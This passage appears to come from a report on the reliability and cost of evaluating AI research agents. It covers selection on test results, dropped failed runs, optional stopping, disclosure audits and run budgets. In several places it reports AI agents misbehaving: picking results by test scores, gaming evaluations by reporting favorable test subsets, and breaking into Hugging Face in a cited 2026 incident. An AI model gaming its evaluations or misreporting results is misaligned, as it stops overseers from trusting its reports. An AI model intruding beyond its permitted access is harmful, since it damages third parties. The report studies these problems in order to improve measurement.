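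| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original results | Agent Laboratory, reversed test results | The AI Scientist v2, original results | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test results strongly influenced both systems. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results about half the time.

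The experiment does not measure how much this inflates scores in practice, where validation and test results usually agree. The inflation depends on the size of the test. With the 10,000 test examples used here and an accuracy of 80 percent, the best of five equally good candidates would gain at most about half a point by luck. With 150 problems and an accuracy near 37 percent, it could gain more than 4 points.

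Readers of a finished paper can rarely detect such selection, because the paper may not mention the rejected candidates. Luo and colleagues had a language model check projects for four kinds of flaw, including selection on test results. For each kind, half the projects had the flaw. The model was right 51 percent of the time, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74 percent when it also saw the system's logs and code.

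For selection on test results, logs and code raised the detection rate from 32 to 67 percent, with false alarms in 27 percent of the sound projects. If one in ten submitted papers had this flaw, only about 22 percent of the papers such an auditor flagged would have it. The auditor could therefore help a reviewer decide which papers to examine more closely, but a flag alone would not justify rejecting a paper.

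An agent can also mistake luck for progress during a run. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared agents' interpretations of their experiments with the logged results. In eight attempts to train a small language model faster than the existing record, 16 percent of the results that agents interpreted as improvements beat the run's best so far. On a set of hardware-design tasks, 29 percent did. Later experiments built on 91 percent of the supposed improvements in the language-model runs and 52 percent in the hardware-design tasks. Noise may not explain all of these errors, since an agent might also compare a result with the wrong baseline.

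### The papers behind three submissions

People also choose among runs. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe submitting three papers written entirely by their system to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, above the workshop's acceptance threshold. The researchers withdrew it, as agreed with the organizers in advance.

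The 2025 report discloses how the researchers chose the papers. They picked three ideas from about 40, ran the system several times on each with different seeds, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. They also state that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, not how often it does so.

The 2025 report doesn't say how many manuscripts were considered for selection. A later account, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), gives the numbers, including a pool of 161 ideas.

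| Subject of the submitted paper | Ideas generated | Attempts at the experiments | Manuscripts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining known components in new ways (passed review) | 25, shared with the next row | 8 | 24 |
| Calibration with mislabeled data | 25, shared with the row above | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The three submissions came from 30 experimental attempts and 37 manuscripts. The researchers argue that the filtering only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers without it. This is a good defense of the claim that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper, but one success in three submissions is not the system's success rate. If none of the 34 unsubmitted manuscripts would have passed, the rate would be one in 37, or about 3 percent. It could be higher if some of them failed the researchers' checks only because of formatting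 errors.

The workshop accepted about 70 percent of its submissions. Getting at least one of three papers accepted is also a pass@3 test, which is easier than getting a particular paper accepted. If each paper had a 20 percent chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would be accepted about half the time.

### Showcased, missing and added runs

Companies and researchers often demonstrate an agent with a single impressive run. The repeated attempts in *Unsatz* suggest how often such a success would recur. When DeepSeek or Gemini solved a problem on the first attempt, further attempts solved it 70 percent of the time (49 of 70), compared with 6 percent (16 of 250) when the first attempt failed. A successful first run was a useful sign of ability on that problem, but it overstated the agent's reliability.

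Leaving out failed runs has a similar effect. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of ten, gives a wrong answer in three and crashes in three. Its success rate is 40 percent if crashes count as failures and 57 percent if the evaluator drops them. Dropping them is fair only if the agent didn't cause the crashes.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined how 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models handle failed, errored or skipped runs. None reported the number of these runs beside the main score. Most dropped some failures without showing a count, and others counted them in the score or recorded them only in a separate log.

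Some studies disclose that they exclude failed runs. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), which tested agents on particle-physics data, made 16 runs of each configuration and states that it reports only the successful ones. Its plots show each successful run as a dot, so readers can count how many are missing. *Automating ML for Science* states that it repeated the whole run if an agent saved no testable model, so its average improvements don't reflect those failures.

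Researchers can also mislead themselves by adding runs until a difference appears, a practice called optional stopping. Suppose two agents are equally good, and a researcher adds one run of each, tests for a difference at the 5 percent level, and repeats until the result is significant. Even if the researcher knows the standard deviation, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19 percent by the 10th run of each agent, 25 percent by the 20th and 32 percent by the 50th. With no limit on the number of runs, a false alarm is eventually certain.

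A less formal version is to repeat a comparison only when the favored agent loses. If two agents are equally good and the researcher runs up to three single-run comparisons, the favored agent will win at least one 88 percent of the time. The researcher might have a plausible reason for each repeat, such as a slow server or an odd first result, without intending to cheat.

### What benchmark papers disclose

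Readers can correct for some of these practices if a paper reports how many attempts produced each score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks. They began after finding two reports whose scores for the same model on the same benchmark differed by about ten points, and they couldn't determine which to cite.

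Each paper received a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it identified the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the resource use, and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported how many tokens, or how much time or money, it took to run the models. Without this information, a reader may be unable to tell whether a score comes from one attempt or from the best of a thousand.

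Some papers that don't report cost still report the number of attempts. The paper that introduced SWE-bench, the set of software problems from which SWE-Bench-Verified was drawn, scored only 0.20 but states that each model generated one solution per problem. Two of the eight agent papers received full marks for model settings, a category that includes how they combined repeated attempts.

The audit is a pilot in which one person scored each paper once. It covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks. The incentive to select good runs may be stronger in the many later papers and company announcements that report scores on those benchmarks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they suggest that evaluation software record the missing details automatically.

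### Remedies and their limits

Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents optional stopping, as do the stricter thresholds of a planned sequential test. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes an agent writes for itself, shows how a fixed plan can correct an early result. In the first 15 runs, which used only three random seeds, eight scores were low, seven were high and none were in between. Runs with the same seed resembled each other, so the 15 runs gave only about as much information as four independent runs.

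The researchers then wrote down a prediction and finished the grading program before making 220 runs with 44 new seeds. The scores again formed two clusters, with only 4 percent in between, but the share of low scores fell from 53 to 18 percent. The study reports both sets of results.

A plan does not help much if nobody can check it, because a researcher can make trial runs first and register a plan only if those runs look promising, or register several studies and publish only one. The plan should also say which crashes will lead to a rerun, because that decision is easy to bias once the scores are known.

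Reporting every run lets readers judge the spread. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, gives the scores from three rounds for each of eight agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 29.7 percent and GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 25.6 percent. But GLM's best round (29.1 percent) beat DeepSeek's worst (27.9 percent), so someone who chose which rounds to report could have reversed their order.

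The main table in *Accelerate Bench* uses the median of the three runs on each task, which keeps one lucky run from setting the score. But a median of three distorts results on pass-or-fail tasks, where it would turn a 30 percent success rate into 22 percent and a 70 percent rate into 78 percent. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) recommends reporting averages with error estimates rather than the best of many evaluations.

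Publishing logs lets others recalculate the score. Masters and colleagues propose that researchers release the full record of each run, the rule that turned the records into a score, and a list of everything the score leaves out. For the same outputs from MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, they found a success rate of 34.2 percent under one definition of success and 13.3 percent under another. Privacy and licensing can prevent a full release, in which case researchers using their format say what is missing and why.

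Readers can use logs to detect selection within the runs that researchers publish, but not to detect runs that were withheld entirely. In a pilot for *Automating ML for Science*, agents gamed the evaluation on five of 12 tasks, in some cases by reporting results only for a favorable part of the test set. The researchers then withheld the test data from the agents, had a separate agent calculate the scores and another inspect the logs, and found no gaming in the main runs. These measures stop an agent from choosing results by their test scores, but a person could still run the agent ten times and publish only one run. A benchmark operator can prevent that by launching and numbering all the runs itself, but it must then bear or recover the cost of running every developer's agent.

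## What adequate measurement costs

To turn a required number of runs into a budget, an evaluator needs the price of a run. The cost of a comparison is

arms × tasks × runs per task × (model tokens + experiment compute + grading) + replacement runs + staff time.

Model tokens are the units of text that the model reads and writes, which providers bill by the million. Experiment compute is the processor time used by the agent's own programs. Replacement runs repeat runs that a server fault ruined. Staff time is spent mostly on checking finished runs for errors and cheating.

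### Pricing one comparison

The HumanEval run in the first section cost $4.62 in model fees and took 9 hours and 20 minutes on an H100. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation prices posted on Hugging Face in April, assumes $2.50 an hour for an H100. At that rate, the GPU time cost about $23 and the whole run about $28. Comparing two agents on this task with 64 runs each, enough to detect an effect size of 0.5, would cost about $3,600. Replacing 5 percent of the runs because of server faults would add about $200.

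Checking the runs could cost more than making them. If a person spends 15 minutes on each of the 128 runs, checking them takes 32 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR assumed that human research engineers cost $150 an hour. At that rate, checking the runs would cost $4,800.

Grading is cheap when a program computes the score, as it does here, but can be expensive when a model does. PaperBench asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and grades the results against 8,316 criteria. With OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, the agent's tokens cost about $400 per paper. Grading cost $66 per paper with a small model as judge, about a seventh of the total, and would have cost about $830 with o1, or two thirds of the total. OpenAI also built a version that grades the code without running it. Evaluating an agent this way costs about $4,200 instead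 of $9,500, but doesn't show whether the replication works.

### What runs cost in practice

The best public cost figures are for short tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run, at September 2025 prices. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of a later, larger set of results from the same leaderboard at about $46,000. That set covers 242 evaluations, each taking one agent through one benchmark, at an average of $190.

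Research tasks cost far more per run. The table converts GPU time to dollars at the April survey's rates, $2.50 an hour for an H100 and $1.50 for the smaller A10. The token costs for MLE-bench and PaperBench are based on 2024 models, and newer models may use more or fewer tokens.

| Benchmark or study | Cost of one run | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $1.84 | Average over nine benchmarks |
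| ResearchGym | $28 | 12 hours on a small GPU, $10 in tokens |
| PostTrainBench, the HumanEval run | $28 | 9.3 hours on an H100, $4.62 in tokens |
| RE-Bench | $20 to $120 | 8 hours on one to six H100s, tokens not included |
| MLE-bench | $73 | 24 hours on an A10, 1.9 million tokens |
| *TasteVal* | Up to $100 | Up to 40 hours on an H100, tokens not included |
| PaperBench | $484 | 12 hours on an A10, $400 in tokens, $66 for grading |
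| Kirgis and colleagues | Up to $3,000 | Tokens over six days |
| METR's NanoGPT task | Up to $10,000 | Spending limit for one model |

METR had six models try to reduce the training time of a small language model, starting from a record-setting version that people had already heavily optimized.

Long runs had a similar cost in one project outside research. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer who kept about 100 coding agents working on the project for 30 days. The agents used 603 billion tokens at a cost of $1.3 million, or about 200 million tokens and $430 per agent per day. Running one agent for six days at that rate would cost about $2,600, close to the limit that Kirgis and colleagues set.

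### Why the price of a run varies

Runs of one configuration differ in cost as well as in score, mainly because some take more turns than others. The model keeps no memory between turns, so the scaffold normally resends the whole conversation every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 input tokens on the first turn and 200,000 on the 200th, for a total of 20.1 million. At $3 per million input tokens, that costs about $60. Doubling the run to 400 turns would roughly quadruple the cost, to about $240.

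Prompt caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores its processing of the earlier conversation and charges less for that part when it is sent again. If the discount is 90 percent, the input for the 200-turn run costs about $6.60 instead of $60. But providers keep the cache only for a limited time, and a research agent may wait hours for a training job. If half the turns, spread evenly through the run, came after the cache had expired, the input would cost about $33. Two runs with the same number of turns can therefore differ severalfold in price because one launched longer experiments.

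Scaffolds can also limit how long the conversation gets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the model replaced earlier turns with a summary whenever the conversation reached 130,000 tokens. The cost per turn then stops rising, although each new summary enters the cache at full price.

Costs differ even more between configurations. On a benchmark of 300 web tasks, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 for one pairing of scaffold and model and $1,577 for another, and the cheaper pairing scored two percentage points higher. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They also had to discard results they had already paid for, after finding that one customer-service scaffold contained examples from the test.

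An evaluator planning a budget should run a pilot with the exact configurations in the study and measure its cost. The pilot should include some long runs, since a few of these can account for much of the total cost.

### The price of different run counts

The table gives the cost of both arms for four of the run counts calculated earlier. The $2 price is the leaderboard's average, rounded up. The other two prices are illustrative, although $5,000 is between the limits set by Kirgis and colleagues and by METR. The totals exclude staff time and replacement runs.

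| Runs per arm | Difference that the study can reliably detect | $2 a run | $300 a run (illustrative) | $5,000 a run (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Effect size of 1.33 | $36 | $5,400 | $90,000 |
| 36 | Effect size of 0.67 | $144 | $21,600 | $360,000 |
| 113 | Effect size of 0.38 | $452 | $67,800 | $1,130,000 |
| 396 | 10 points in how often an agent picks the good direction | $1,584 | $237,600 | $3,960,000 |

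These prices are for single attempts at a task. Each of the 9 runs per arm in Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation covered 500 software problems. At $2 per problem, the two arms together cost $18,000, whereas 18 attempts at a single problem would cost $36. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, according to the April survey.

The last row assumes that the evaluator records each agent's choice of direction. Using final scores instead would take 1,600 runs per arm, which would cost $16 million at $5,000 a run.

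Recording the choice also allows cheaper runs, because the evaluator can stop a run once the agent has chosen a direction. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did so within the first day of six. If a $5,000 run spends money evenly over six days, stopping after one day cuts the last cell of the table from $3.96 million to $660,000. The shorter runs would not show whether an agent later abandons a bad direction.

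### Who can afford which study

Kapoor and colleagues' $40,000 is a fair guide to what a well-supported university group can spend on one evaluation. They had money from several foundations and free credits from OpenAI, and still skipped a $20,000 item. A group with $40,000 can pay for everything in the $2 column and the first two rows at $300. It can find out whether an agent ever succeeds at a long project and detect a large difference between agents on tasks that take a few hours, but it can't pay for even nine $5,000 projects per arm.

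A university group could, however, study prioritization without long runs by giving both agents the same saved project states, as suggested earlier for MIRA. Each decision may cost only a few dollars in tokens. The main expense would be expert judgment, at about $30,000 for 396 choices from each agent, assuming 15 minutes per choice and $150 an hour. Running the chosen experiments to see which choice was better would cost extra.

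An independent evaluator such as METR can afford more runs. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. At $5,000 per run, a study with 36 runs per arm would take about half a percent of that sum, and one with 396 runs per arm about 6 percent. METR could afford either study occasionally, but not for every pair of new models, and the money also has to pay for staff and other projects. METR says some AI companies have also given it access and free tokens. The tokens stretch its budget but make it dependent on companies whose models it evaluates.

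Incident investigations compete with repeated evaluation runs for money. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, according to the summary reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR said in October that the six days used about $400,000 in API credits and that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. These figures are for investigating one incident, not for repeated benchmark runs, so they can't be used to work out an evaluation's cost per run. But understanding what agents did can cost as much as a large experiment, since $400,000 would also pay for 40 runs in each of two arms at $5,000 per run.

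Software can reduce the labor of reading logs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released an open-source tool in October 2026 that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Leading laboratories can afford every study in the table. The most expensive cell is about $4 million, and a laboratory would pay less than that to test its own models. If 70 percent of OpenAI's price is margin, as Fortune relays from an earlier report, $5,000 of API use costs OpenAI about $1,500. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent 3 million GPU hours on its own investigation of the break-in, and estimates the cost at about $4 million on older chips or $15 million on newer ones. The compute still has other uses, though, and a laboratory comparing dozens of versions of a model during training can't spend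 millions on each pair.

### Longer runs or more of them

With a fixed budget, longer runs mean fewer runs. If a run costs c and the effect size is d, each arm costs 16c/d² under the sample-size formula. Doubling the length and price of each run saves money only if it raises the effect size by more than 41 percent. Going from $300 runs to $5,000 runs would require an effect size about four times as large.

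That rule assumes that short and long runs would favor the same agent. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) presents evidence suggesting that token limits distort comparisons. AISI measured each model's 80 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, on its own computer-security tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the estimated trend among leading models over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only with at least 10 million tokens.

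The distortion is worst for long tasks. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours. With a lower limit, every model would have failed, even over a hundred runs.

A short limit can also rank two agents in the wrong order if one improves early and the other improves late. Autoresearch and The AI Scientist v2 ended almost level in *FML-bench*, but Autoresearch made its gains earlier, so stopping both halfway would probably have shown Autoresearch clearly ahead. Repeating the shortened runs more times would have made that lead look more certain, but no more useful for predicting how the agents would compare on longer projects.

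McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together used the same number of tokens. The table gives averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | Solved by one long run | Solved by at least one of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
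| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The short runs had ten chances to succeed, so the last column overstates how well a typical short run did. On the expert questions, several quick attempts were clearly better than one long one. On the other three benchmarks, where agents use tools over many turns, ten chances barely made up for the shorter length. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, although that test used only 12 problems. Research projects are more like the tool-using tasks than the expert questions, so cutting runs to a tenth of their length to make room for ten repeats would probably give a precise measurement of short-run performance, which is not what the evaluation is meant to measure.

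Raising the token limit also stops helping at some point. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points on average. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, with large differences between models. A higher limit also costs less than its size suggests, because many runs end before reaching it. When models got no feedback on their answers, only 8 percent of runs on SWE-Bench Pro used all their tokens, compared with 34 percent on Terminal-Bench.

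Evaluators can use a few long runs to find the length beyond which scores stop improving. McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each run first reached its final score, so they could calculate the results at every smaller limit without rerunning the agents. AISI is developing a similar check to find the smallest budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. An evaluator could make five long runs per agent, see where the scores level off, and spend the rest of the budget on runs of that length. This method is less reliable when agents know their deadline, because an agent given one hour may plan differently from the same agent in the first hour of a week-long run.

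### Whether adequate measurement is unaffordable

Large differences need few runs, so measuring research agents properly is not necessarily limited to a few companies, even at $5,000 a run. Detecting an effect size of 2 takes six runs per arm, or $60,000 in total. Longer tasks may also make some differences larger. AISI's results imply that the gap between an older model and a newer one grows as both get more tokens. This helps evaluators tell whether a new generation is better than the last. It helps less with two rival models released in the same month, and not at all when both agents fail every project, as all nine did in Lee and colleagues' study.

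Falling token prices are a second reason for optimism. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80 percent after its release. But spending per run also depends on task length. AISI estimates that the number of tokens needed grows roughly as the time a human would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long would need 5 to 10 times as many tokens, and an 80 percent price cut would offset the increase only at the bottom of that range. AISI earlier estimated that time horizons on its security tasks doubled every 4.7 months, which implies a tenfold increase in about 16 months. Token prices would have to fall by 80 to 90 percent every 16 months to keep the price of a run at the limit of the best models' abilities constant. AISI's rounded examples (millions of tokens for an hour's work and billions for a week's) suggest that token use may grow even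 more steeply.

Prices might fall that fast for a given model, but evaluators usually want to test the newest one, which often launches at a high price. Newer models can also save money by using fewer tokens. On four of six benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. Token prices affect only part of the bill, however. If they fell by 80 percent, the HumanEval run would cost $24 instead of $28, because most of its cost is GPU time.

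Public logs can also save money. Kapoor and colleagues released all of theirs, and the April survey argues that researchers often pay again for results that somebody else already has. If public logs include a very large number of runs of one agent, a new study only has to run the other agent, and only half as many times. At $300 a run, the comparison that took 113 runs per arm would then take 57 runs in total and cost about $17,000 instead of $67,800. Past results also help evaluators choose tasks. Keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts solved cut the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 with little change in the rankings. The survey found no general method of this kind for benchmarks in which the agents train models.

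Old runs are a fair baseline only if the configuration and environment haven't changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name. New models have no logs, and almost none exist for long projects. Kirgis and colleagues' five runs are too few and too varied to serve as a baseline. A hundred runs of one configuration on one such project would cost up to $300,000 in model fees. Other groups could then compare their agents with those runs at much lower cost, for as long as the model remained a useful comparison.
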